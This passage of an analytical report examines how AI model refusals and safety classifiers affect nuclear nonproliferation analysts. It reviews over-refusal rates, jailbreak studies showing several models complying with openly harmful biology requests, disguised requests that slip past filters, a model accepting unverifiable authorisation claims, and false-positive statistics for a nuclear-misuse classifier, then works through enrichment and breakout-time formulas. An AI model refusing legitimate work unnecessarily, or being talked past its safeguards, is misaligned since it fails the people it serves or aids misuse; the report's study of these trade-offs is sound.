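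An 85 per cent cut is large, but it does not show how often the filter still goes wrong. If the cut applied evenly to the licensing questions, the refusal rate would fall from 17.4 to about 2.6 per cent, but the cut is almost certainly uneven. Anthropic expected the main benefit to go to everyday health questions, teaching and clinical work. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research, and it planned separate access for vetted scientists.

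Nuclear restrictions could improve unevenly in the same way. A developer can greatly reduce false alarms by letting through students' questions about reactors and journalists' questions about treaties, while specialists notice little change. Averages across all users hide this difference. According to Okonkwo and colleagues, Anthropic had reported that Fable 5's safeguards affected fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, which would have been a poor guide to how often they affected someone diagnosing rare diseases.

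Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, its safety report of 1 September, contains a more reassuring result, that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests that discussed sensitive topics". However, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, the version for vetted users, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. The result therefore shows how readily the underlying model answers, not what happens after the public version's filters check a request. Anthropic expected Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters to keep blocking some harmless uses, though fewer than Fable 5's had at launch.

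### Misuse that gets through

Restrictions also fail to stop some misuse. The Government Accountability Office found in November 2026 that the guardrails on leading AI models do not reliably prevent dangerous help. When Weidener and colleagues tested models with openly harmful biology requests, seven models refused all 75 attempts, while Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 each refused only one. Models from the same company also differed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused every attempt, but its smaller GPT-5.4 Mini refused only eight. A malicious user can choose the most permissive model, which limits the protection that stricter models provide.

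These numbers may overstate the danger because the researchers counted whether a model complied, and no biologist judged whether the answers would have worked. A wrong or superficial answer gives a malicious user little help. But the numbers may also understate the danger, because the requests stated their harmful aim openly. A model that refuses all such requests may still help with a disguised one, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated users make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

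A filter that reduces one error often increases the other. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The balance for nuclear questions also depends on how few of the people asking are dangerous. Suppose that 10,000 people ask detailed questions about enrichment and ten of them work for a secret weapons programme. A filter that catches 90 per cent of the ten and wrongly blocks 10 per cent of everyone else would stop nine weapons workers and 999 others. The figures are invented, but they show why even a fairly accurate filter would mostly stop innocent people. Supporters of strict limits could accept blocking the 999 if the nine could not get the information elsewhere.

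### What a refused analyst can use instead

The simplest substitute is a fallback model from the same developer. In Okonkwo and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4.8, then Fable 5's designated substitute, scored 95.0 per cent on the licensing questions, almost as well as Fable 5 did on those it answered. On harder questions from specialist exams, Fable 5 was right on 66 per cent of those it answered and Opus 4.8 on 53 per cent of the whole set. With images, the scores were 80 and 62 per cent. The comparison is loose because the models did not answer exactly the same questions, but it suggests that an expert loses little by using a fallback for routine work and considerably more for difficult work.

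The fallback may also not happen. None of the 1,945 refusals in the study led to an answer from another model. The researchers thought this contradicted Anthropic's documentation, but API users must switch fallback on, and the researchers may not have done so. Without fallback, one refusal can end an automated task. A model that refused 5 per cent of steps at random would finish a 20-step task only about 36 per cent of the time.

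Specialist software is the older alternative. An analyst can calculate a plant's output in a spreadsheet, and laboratory staff have simulation programs far more reliable than a chatbot's arithmetic. But many of those programs are export-controlled, and they cannot read a shipping document in Turkish or summarise thirty inspection reports. Almeldein and colleagues also suggest secure AI platforms that a single institution owns and can use with its private technical data. A national laboratory could afford one more easily than a four-person institute.

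An open-weight model is the most complete substitute because it can read and write as well as calculate. An institute that runs one on its own computers doesn't need a developer's permission for each request or have to send confidential documents to a company. It can also keep the same version for years, which helps others reproduce its results. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3.2 refused none of the benign biology requests. Some open-weight models are less permissive. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super refused 89 per cent of the openly harmful requests, while Llama refused 1.3 per cent. A low refusal rate doesn't mean that a model would answer an analyst's nuclear questions correctly.

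There are signs that refusals push customers towards other models. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards kept intervening. This is one founder's account of software developers, but an analyst with a deadline has the same incentive to switch.

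A refusal harms an analyst to the extent that the best answer he can get elsewhere is worse than the one he wanted or takes time to find. How much it hinders a weapon-maker also depends on what he can get elsewhere, so better alternative sources reduce both the harm to analysts and the protection against misuse.

A government with a weapons programme can buy computers and hire people to adapt a model. A small institute may have neither the money nor the staff to do so, in which case refusals would hinder its analysts more than the government they are meant to stop. The case for restrictions is strongest where the best commercial models can do something relevant to weapons that no open-weight model can, and weakest for calculations that any model can do.

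### A study that would measure the cost

Researchers could measure how much restrictions hinder nuclear analysts with methods that biologists already use. They would collect real tasks from each of the five groups of analysts and pair each task with a similar request that a model ought to refuse. The pairs might look like this:

| Group | Request a model should answer | Matched request it should refuse |
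|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards staff | Suggest causes for a gap in a plant's material accounts | Hide the gap from inspectors |
| Government and laboratory specialists | Judge what a foreign plant could produce | Raise the plant's output for a weapons programme |
| Independent open-source analysts | Match satellite images of a suspected site with public records | Disguise the site from satellites |
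| Disarmament verification researchers | Compare ways to confirm that a state has dismantled a warhead | Pass off a fake warhead as a real one |
| Investigators of illicit trade | Trace the owners of a suspected front company | Set up a front company to buy controlled parts |

Some requests would not clearly belong in either column. For example, an inspector looking for missing material may need to think through how a state could hide it. The study should include such cases, and specialists would have to agree beforehand on how much help is acceptable.

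The researchers would send each request to several commercial models and at least one open-weight model, through both the chat window and the API, with fallback on and off. They would also vary the user's background. One version would give none, a second would claim a job at a research institute, and a third would come from an account whose owner the developer had checked. Only the third would show what vetting can add. A model that helps more after an unsupported claim also helps impostors more, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

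Experts who don't know which model wrote an answer would then grade it twice, once for its use to the analyst and once for its use to a weapon-maker. The second grade must come from people with weapons knowledge, who may be able to publish a score but not their reasons. Grading would catch partial answers that a count of refusals misses. To measure how much refusals matter, the researchers should also have a separate group of analysts do the same tasks with only spreadsheets, search engines and open-weight models, and compare the time taken and the mistakes made.

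The sample would have to be fairly large. To estimate a refusal rate p to within a margin d, with 95 per cent confidence, the number of separate requests needed is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

If the true rate is about 5 per cent and the margin of error is two percentage points, each group needs about 460 requests, or 2,300 for all five. Repeating the same request shows whether a model responds consistently but does not replace new requests.

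Developers would need to cooperate, since an account that sends hundreds of suspicious nuclear questions might otherwise be suspended before the test is finished. They could also let cleared experts examine a random sample of the nuclear conversations their filters had blocked, to show how many came from people doing legitimate work. The researchers should keep the most sensitive requests private, as Weidener and colleagues did with their 15 openly harmful ones, and publish only the results for each model. They should also ask analysts what they have stopped asking AI models, because neither the test nor the developers' records would contain those questions.

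## How nuclear security agencies help set refusal boundaries

An AI developer can ask scientists at almost any university which biology questions are dangerous, but most of the people who could answer the same question about nuclear weapons work for governments and may not be free to explain their answers. Anthropic's work with the NNSA is the best-documented attempt to work around this problem.

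### From red-teaming to a classifier

NNSA staff began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reports that they worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading commercial model. The company used its partnership with Amazon's cloud business to prepare Claude for government use. Anthropic did not disclose what the testers found, so outsiders do not know whether the models gave any dangerous help.

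After a year of this, Anthropic and the NNSA began to build a safeguard. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs in a form the company could read, and two of Anthropic's teams turned it into a classifier that labels conversations in real time. The NNSA also supplied example prompts, from which Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some benign. Anthropic ran the classifier on these and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked that the labels were right. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

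The artificial prompts let the NNSA keep its secrets and Anthropic keep its users' conversations private. Anthropic considered the differences between a security agency and a private company harder to overcome than any technical problem.

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the classifier was running on some Claude traffic as an experiment. It described the classifier as a way to monitor misuse and did not say that a flag would stop Claude from answering, so an analyst could have been flagged without noticing. The NNSA helped decide which conversations count as concerning, but Anthropic decides whether a flag leads to a refusal, an account review or no action.

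### What the test results can show

In Anthropic's published test, the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the weapons prompts and missed the other 5.2 per cent. It flagged none of the benign prompts, and 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct overall. Axios had to correct a story that described the missed weapons prompts as harmless conversations labelled as harmful.

For analysts, the most important number is how many benign prompts the test contained. Anthropic did not publish it, but the percentages imply it. If h is the share of prompts that were harmful, then

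0.948h + 1 × (1 − h) = 0.962

which gives an h of about 0.73. About 27 per cent of the prompts were therefore benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the total at more than 300, which suggests roughly 80 benign prompts and 220 harmful ones, of which the classifier missed about 11.

The classifier made no errors on 80 harmless conversations, which is a good result from a small sample. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7 per cent of harmless conversations would still make no errors on 80 of them about 5 per cent of the time (0.963^80 ≈ 0.05). At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the true false-positive rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 3.7 per cent. The detection rate was measured on more prompts and is probably between 91 and 97 per cent.

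Even these ranges assume that the prompts were independent and that nobody had tuned the classifier on them. Anthropic generated the prompts from the NNSA's examples, so many may have been variations on the same few questions. It also refined the classifier after each round of feedback, and Axios reported that the company used the artificial prompts for both training and testing. If the published score came from prompts that had guided the refinements, the classifier would probably do worse on new ones.

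Anthropic called the results preliminary, but they were good enough to justify a trial on part of its traffic. The company also thought they suggested that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, though 80 prompts are too few to establish that.

### Why most flags could still be wrong

The false-positive rate matters so much because very few people who ask about nuclear subjects are building a weapon. The share of flags that are correct is

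(s × m) / (s × m + f × (1 − m))

where s is the share of malign conversations the classifier detects, m is the share of all nuclear conversations that are malign, and f is the share of benign conversations it wrongly flags. As a purely hypothetical case, suppose that one nuclear conversation in 1,000 is malign and that the classifier detects 94.8 per cent of those. The table shows what would happen in 100,000 conversations at three false-positive rates, all of them compatible with the published test.

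| Benign conversations wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 3.7% | 95 | 3,696 | 2.5% |

With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, ten of every eleven flagged conversations would be innocent, even though the classifier would label almost 99 per cent of all conversations correctly. If one conversation in 10,000 were malicious, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. To show that the false-positive rate is below 0.1 per cent, testers would need to run about 3,000 benign prompts without the classifier flagging any of them.

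Some real users' conversations about Middle East news were wrongly flagged, so the false-positive rate in actual use is not zero. Anthropic corrected those labels with hierarchical summarisation, a second step in which a tool reviews several flagged conversations together.

A second step that cleared nine out of ten false flags in the 1 per cent case and kept all the correct ones would raise the share of correct flags from 9 per cent to about half. Anthropic has not published the real figures. The extra context also may not help an analyst as much as it helped people following the news. Twenty conversations about the capacity, uranium stock and inspection history of one country's enrichment plant may look more suspicious together than any one of them alone.

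Anthropic also reported that the classifier caught deliberately concerning prompts sent to Claude by some of its own testers, who did not know about the classifier. This shows that the classifier works outside the original test, but the testers were not trying to pass for inspectors or academics, which a weapons programme using a commercial model would have good reason to do.

### Whether the test included analysts' questions

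Anthropic names nuclear energy, medicine and policy as subjects that the indicators should treat as harmless, and mentions education and research when discussing the results. It does not say whether any of the benign prompts resembled the work of inspectors, verification researchers or people who trace smuggling. A question about the history of a treaty fits easily under policy, but an estimate of breakout time is harder to place because it involves the same quantities and enrichment levels that a weapons programme has to consider.

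If ten of the 80 benign prompts came from this kind of work and the classifier classified all ten correctly, its false-positive rate for analysts could still be as high as 26 per cent. If none of the prompts came from this work, the test does not measure that rate. The classifier might handle analysts' questions well, but an overall rate based mostly on prompts from students, patients and engineers would not show it.

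The NNSA could easily fill this gap because its nonproliferation specialists ask these questions themselves. They could write several hundred realistic prompts without revealing secrets, and Anthropic could publish the error rate for those prompts separately. But NNSA staff have little personal reason to press for this, since they can use classified systems when a commercial model refuses.

### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

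OpenAI's closest known cooperation with the nuclear agencies is over government scientists' use of its models. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that the company's o3 model was running on its Venado supercomputer, which it had moved to a classified network earlier that year. Researchers from all three NNSA laboratories share the machine, and its planned uses include studying how plutonium ages. The laboratory did not say whether o3 refuses fewer requests there than it does for the public.

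OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes a memorandum, signed that December, that sets up a framework for sharing information and agreeing on later projects. OpenAI also describes safety evaluations with Los Alamos, which concern bioscience, particularly how scientists can use AI safely in a laboratory. OpenAI has argued that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It now has models in such a setting, but its account of the partnership doesn't mention testing whether they could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

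The Los Alamos work shows that AI can serve the five groups of analysts very differently. A cleared specialist can discuss sensitive material with a leading model inside a secure network, while an independent researcher must use the public version and may get a refusal. In June 2026 the NNSA (2026) launched a cloud system with Amazon for secret information, including Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons information. If commercial models become available on it, the gap in AI access between cleared and independent analysts will probably grow.

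### Government testing agreements

The US government also tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The agreements allow testing in classified environments.

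The May announcement does not mention nuclear weapons, but NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a related group, TRAINS, that coordinates research and testing across government, including on radiological and nuclear security. The Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories were among its first members in 2024, and more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. Its members can therefore draw on nuclear expertise when they help CAISI evaluate a model. None of this shows how many of the 40 evaluations dealt with nuclear questions, or whether a result led a developer to change what its model refuses.

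These evaluations also differ from the NNSA's work with Anthropic in what they measure. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards so that evaluators can find out what the models can do. This is a sensible way to look for dangerous capabilities, but it does not measure how often the safeguards block an inspector. A government that tests only for dangerous help will tend to find more reasons to tighten limits than to loosen them.

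Developers take part voluntarily, and the terms can change with the administration. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported that CAISI had renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. According to the Associated Press, an executive order in June 2026 set up a framework for federal agencies to examine the most advanced models, with the developers' consent, for up to a month before release.

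### Sharing the approach with other developers and countries

Anthropic said in 2025 that it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members also include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so that other companies could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that they could do so easily. The announcement is not evidence that any of the other companies adopted the classifier or received the list of indicators.

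If every large developer used the same list of indicators, a weapon-maker or an analyst refused by one company would have less to gain from trying another. At present, differences between companies partly protect honest users from any one company's mistakes. With a shared list, a badly chosen indicator would affect the analyst everywhere except on open-weight models.

It is harder to establish what British, French and Chinese nuclear agencies do with AI developers. All three countries have weapons specialists who could draw up their own lists of warning signs. These might differ from the American list because their weapon designers know different things and their governments worry about different neighbours. Comparing the lists could expose mistakes, but each list also gives some idea of what its compilers consider important in weapons work, so the four governments are unlikely to exchange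 them freely.

### Nuclear risk in developers' frameworks

While the classifier was being tested on real traffic, nuclear weapons were becoming less prominent in Anthropic's published safety rules, though the 2025 rules still named them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that year, it introduced safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, concentrating at first on biology. Its 2025 risk policy also included a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop such weapons.

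Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version in force since 8 July) sets weapons thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons. Another threshold covers AI that dramatically speeds up research in key fields, such as weapons development, so nuclear work could in principle fall under it. But Anthropic currently assesses that threshold only for research on AI itself.

Anthropic's risk reports also have no nuclear category. *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, examines four categories of catastrophic risk, and the August edition has three, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The Anthropic system card of 1 September for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports chemical and biological evaluations in detail but has no nuclear section. For biology and chemistry, specialists tried to plan attacks with the model's help and scored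 its contribution from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple search) to 4 (insights that few experts could provide). There is no comparable published score for nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's usage policy still bans nuclear weapons work, and the company says that its risk reports concentrate on a small number of priorities but that it considers other risks important too. It may have concluded, as OpenAI has, that the difficulty of obtaining fissile material makes nuclear weapons a less urgent problem for a chatbot developer than biological ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is consistent with this view. It covers seven areas in which the company disrupted misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, including biology and conventional weapons but not nuclear weapons. However, Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, so the absence of a nuclear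 case does not prove that nobody tried.

Amazon has taken a more open approach. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) treats nuclear and radiological weapons as separate subjects. Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The researchers recruited people with little specialist training and asked them to plan attacks in a controlled exercise. One group used only public tools such as a search engine, a second had the model being tested from the start, and a third planned without it and then revised the plan with its help. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them.

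This design directly measures uplift, the difference a model makes beyond what people can already find. The model's instructions sometimes reached expert level across the subjects tested, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement in the plans only for radiological weapons. That distinction matters to nuclear analysts because a filter may flag a detailed and accurate answer that doesn't make an attack more likely to succeed.

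The study does not settle where the nuclear limit should be. Its nuclear scenario concerned obtaining and smuggling, not enrichment or weapon design, and its participants were far less skilled than the staff of a government programme. A model that adds little to a beginner's plan might still save an experienced engineer months. But Gupta and colleagues published their definitions and scoring method, so critics can challenge them, whereas nobody outside the NNSA and Anthropic can challenge the list of indicators.

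### Secret criteria and one government's interests

There is still a good case for involving the NNSA. Without its advice, a company would have to guess which nuclear details are dangerous, and a cautious company would probably guess too broadly. It might flag every technical question about enrichment, including those whose answers are in any textbook. Someone who knows what holds a weapons programme back can tell the company not to flag such questions. Good advice could therefore reduce both the number of analysts who are wrongly flagged and the number of weapon-makers who get through.

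The NNSA also has a reason to keep the indicators secret. If it published them, a weapons official could reword his questions to avoid each one, and he might learn from the list which problems American designers consider most important. Critics such as Khlaaf doubt that the classifier protects much, but publishing the indicators would weaken whatever protection it provides.

Secrecy makes errors hard to correct, however. An analyst whose request is refused cannot tell whether the subject was sensitive, the wording set off the classifier by mistake, or a different filter was responsible. If the classifier only flags the conversation for monitoring, the analyst may never know it was flagged. Anthropic's account of the project describes no procedure for challenging an indicator. Anthropic's staff might be unable to judge a complaint, because the NNSA could give them an indicator without the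 secret information that explains it. The complaint would have to reach someone at the agency who knows the reason for the indicator and has the authority to change the list.

The NNSA also has interests of its own, because it helps maintain the American arsenal, which independent researchers study along with the nuclear programs of North Korea and Iran. American officials may not want analysts to discuss estimates of American warhead numbers, or of the undeclared stockpile of a country friendly to Washington, even though those estimates would help nobody build a bomb. There is no evidence that the NNSA has put such questions on its list. But the list is secret, and Claude also applies it to researchers in other countries, who have to trust that such questions aren't on it.

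The June order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave those researchers some reason for caution. Anthropic did not think the government's concern justified the order. By 1 July, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that the Commerce Department would allow the models to return. The order did not concern nuclear questions, but it showed that the US government can change who may use an American model, and reverse that decision, within a few weeks.

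Political disputes can also disrupt the help that agencies' experts give AI companies. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, reported in September that Anthropic had failed to overturn a Defense Department label more often given to firms with suspected ties to hostile governments. The NNSA belongs to the Energy Department, so the label does not necessarily end its work with Anthropic, but that department began its own review of the company's contracts earlier in the year. It is unclear whether NNSA staff still update the indicators. If they have stopped, Claude may be using a list from 2025 with models far more capable than the ones the agency tested.

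Anthropic's risk policy contains a possible remedy for part of this. It provides for outside reviewers to read confidential versions of its risk reports and publish their opinion, including whether the company was right to withhold what it did. Reviewers with security clearances could examine the nuclear classifier in the same way. They could publish how often it flags each kind of analyst and whether any indicator seems to protect a government from embarrassment, without revealing the indicators. Anthropic would first have to extend the arrangement to nuclear weapons, which its risk reports no longer treat as a category. The reviewers would almost certainly be Americans, because the NNSA would be unlikely to show anyone else the reasons behind its list.

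## Estimating enrichment capacity, breakout time and stockpiles

An analyst who asks a chatbot to estimate a breakout time is asking for much the same calculation a power company does when it orders reactor fuel. The formulas have been in textbooks for decades, and analysts who disagree about a country's breakout time usually disagree about which numbers to put into them.

### Separative work

An enrichment plant divides the uranium it takes in, the feed, into a product with more uranium-235 and a waste stream with less. No uranium disappears on the way, so the masses must balance, both for uranium as a whole and for uranium-235 alone:

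F = P + W

f × F = p × P + w × W

F, P and W are the masses of feed, product and waste in kilograms. The small letters f, p and w are the shares of uranium-235 in each, written as fractions. Together the equations give the feed that a plant needs for a given amount of product:

F = P × (p − w) / (f − w)

The separative work S, in SWU, is

S = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

where V is the "value function", x stands for any share of uranium-235 and ln is the natural logarithm:

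V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for an even mixture of uranium-235 and uranium-238 and rises as the material approaches either pure form. Separative work is the value of the material leaving the plant minus the value of the material entering it. It measures how much the plant has separated the two isotopes, regardless of the type of machine used.

Take one kilogram of reactor fuel at 4.5 per cent, made from natural uranium at 0.711 per cent, with 0.3 per cent uranium-235 left in the waste. The plant needs 10.22 kilograms of natural uranium and leaves 9.22 kilograms of waste. V is 2.780 for the fuel, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the natural uranium, so

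S = 1 × 2.780 + 9.22 × 5.771 − 10.22 × 4.869 ≈ 6.2 SWU

If the operator leaves 0.25 per cent uranium-235 in the waste, the same kilogram takes about 6.9 SWU but only 9.2 kilograms of natural uranium. Operators set this level according to prices. When natural uranium is expensive and the plant has spare capacity, it pays to extract more uranium-235 from it.

To get a time, the analyst divides the enrichment work required by the plant's capacity. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists the capacity of Brazil's civilian plant at Resende as 50,000 to 60,000 SWU a year. Suppose the plant made only this fuel and had to produce 20 tonnes, roughly a year's supply for a large reactor.

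| Assumed capacity | Time with 0.3% in the waste | Time with 0.25% in the waste |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 SWU a year | 25 months | 27 months |
| 50,000 SWU a year | 30 months | 33 months |

Changing the waste assumption alone changes the answer by about 10 per cent, changing the capacity assumption changes it by 20 per cent, and changing both changes it by a third. Germany's Gronau plant, at 3.6 million SWU a year, could fill the same order in about two weeks. A plant may also produce less than its listed capacity. Japan's plant at Rokkasho has a larger listed capacity than Resende's but has produced no enriched uranium since 2019.

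### From reactor fuel to breakout time

In early 2025, Iran's main enrichment plant, at Natanz, had a capacity of 48,000 to 60,000 SWU a year, about the same as Resende. A plant of that size would need more than two years to fuel one large reactor, yet American officials thought Iran could, within days, make enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb.

Both can be true because a breakout estimate uses the same steps with a different target and starting stock. The target is one significant quantity, which is kilograms of uranium, whereas the reactor needs tonnes. The starting stock is whatever enriched uranium the country already has, which has already lost most of its uranium-238. Albright and Stricker's *Iranian Breakout Study Drastically Overestimates Time to Nuclear Weapon* puts the work needed from 3.5 per cent material at roughly a third of that needed from natural uranium. From 20 or 60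 per cent, little work remains. Analysts then allow for losses and for the time needed to switch the plant from its normal operation.

Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, estimated Iran's breakout time at about three months in *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, published by the Washington Institute in March 2015. The nuclear agreement reached that July limited Iran's enrichment capacity and capped its stock at 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process, enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* explains that the limits on capacity and stock together lengthened the breakout time to a year or more. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and from 2019 Iran exceeded the limits step by step. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020)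 and the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) give most of the later figures.

| Date | Published breakout time | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | About 3 months | Heinonen |
| 2016 to 2019, with the agreement's limits in place | About 12 months | US government |
| June 2020 | 3 to 6 months | Range given by the Arms Control Association |
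| March 2022 | As little as one week | US State Department |
| May 2025 | "Probably less than one week" | US Defense Intelligence Agency |

Iran's breakout time would have stayed shorter than before even if the old limits had returned, because Iran had installed more powerful centrifuges and learned to run them. In May 2025, David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington calculated that Iran could break out in as little as four and a half months under those limits, according to Iran International. He wanted any new agreement to make Iran destroy the equipment, because Iran could take centrifuges back out of storage.

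Breakout estimates leave out a great deal. The twelve-month estimate for Iran assumed that it would use its declared plants, although the US government thought secret plants more likely. It also counted material for only one bomb, and the Arms Control Association thinks a state is very unlikely to take such a risk for one untested weapon. Breakout estimates also don't measure intent. Iran's fell from a year to a few months between 2019 and 2020, but the State Department still saw no decision to build a weapon.

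Newspaper readers can easily confuse breakout time with the time needed to build a bomb. Slattery, Landay and Banco (2026), in *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say*, reported that before the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025, American agencies estimated Iran would need nine months to build a weapon, and that afterwards they estimated a year. The estimate was still a year in May 2026, after a second round of attacks. In the spring of 2025, the official American estimates were less than one week for breakout and nine months for a weapon.

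### Why analysts get different answers

During the negotiations before the 2015 agreement, an Iranian website published an apparently semi-official study which concluded that Iran would need at least 18 months to make enough uranium for a weapon. The Washington Free Beacon's *U.S., Iran Experts Dispute Nuclear Bomb 'Breakout' Timeline* quotes the study as saying that the "required time span is in years" for the whole bomb. Albright and Stricker took the study's data and changed one assumption at a time.

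| Assumption | Enrichment time |
|---|---|
| The Iranian study's figures, before any time for changing the plant over | 12 to 18 months |
| Allow for losses once instead of twice | 6.7 to 10.5 months |
| Start from Iran's 3.5 per cent stock instead of natural uranium | 2.2 to 3.5 months |
| Count all the older machines Iran had installed, not only those running | 1.1 to 1.8 months |
| Add some weeks for changing the plant over | Roughly 2 to 3 months |

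Some of the corrections are stronger than others. Counting losses twice is a mistake, and a government in a hurry would almost certainly use the tonnes of enriched uranium it already owned. Whether Iran could have promptly started about 9,000 idle machines was a matter of judgement, and assuming it could is enough to halve the estimated breakout time. Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress of CNS also published a critique of the Iranian study. An analyst writing a similar critique today would naturally ask an AI model to redo the calculations under different assumptions.

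Experts on the same side of the argument also disagreed. In February 2015 Albright told Al-Monitor (2015) that Iran's breakout time would be a year if it kept 6,000 centrifuges and 500 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. A few weeks later Heinonen calculated seven to eight months for 6,500 centrifuges and the same stockpile. Members of Congress who read both estimates might have concluded that one of the experts was wrong or biased.

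Most of the gap probably comes from the assumed output of each machine. Heinonen wrote that the machines had been producing between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year each, and he used 1. In their reply to the Iranian study, Albright and Stricker favoured the bottom of a similar range. If Heinonen had used 0.75, his estimate would have risen from seven to eight months to about nine to eleven. Albright and Stricker also assumed that producing a bomb's worth of enriched uranium from natural uranium takes 6,000 SWU, while Heinonen used 5,000. That difference and the 500 extra machines account for the rest of the gap. Al-Monitor did not print Albright's inputs for the February figure, so this reconstruction assumes that his views were the same as in the reply.

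Neither text states how much uranium-235 the plant would leave in the waste, the assumption that changed the result of the reactor example by 10 per cent. The US government was no more open about its own calculation. Heinonen noted that his results fell short of its one-year goal and that it was important to know which inputs it had used.

### What is known about Iran's stock

The last figures with any inspection behind them are for 13 June 2025, the day the attacks began. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) puts the total stock of enriched uranium at 9,874.9 kilograms. Of this, 834.4 kilograms was in other chemical forms and the rest was uranium in hexafluoride gas:

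| Enrichment | Uranium |
|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg |

These figures are estimates, even though they include decimal places. The IAEA based them on its inspectors' findings, Iran's reports up to 12 June and the past performance of the plants. The agency had itself verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

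The 60 per cent material made up about a twentieth of the gas but caused most of the alarm. It contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but added, as PBS reported, that this did not mean Iran had one. American intelligence had given a figure of "more than a dozen" in November 2024, but for Iran's whole stock.

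Since then outsiders have lost track of both inputs to a breakout estimate, the enriched uranium stockpile and the number of centrifuges. In June 2026 the IAEA could not give the stockpile's size, composition or location. It also did not know how many centrifuges Iran had, because it had not seen the workshops that make them since February 2021. Commercial satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran stored its more highly enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles carried.

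Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the attacks. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported on 13 November that the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Six days later, Iran still had not let inspectors return to the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

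Some evidence points the other way. The Institute for Science and International Security judged that the June 2025 strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to producing weapon-grade uranium at the three sites, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Iran's foreign minister says the enriched uranium is under rubble and Iran has no plan to recover it. American and Iranian officials both said in 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment. Any breakout time that an analyst or an AI model gives for Iran today therefore depends on guesses about whether Iran can reach the uranium and has a working plant anywhere, and an honest answer would state those guesses before giving the number.

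### Plutonium and warheads

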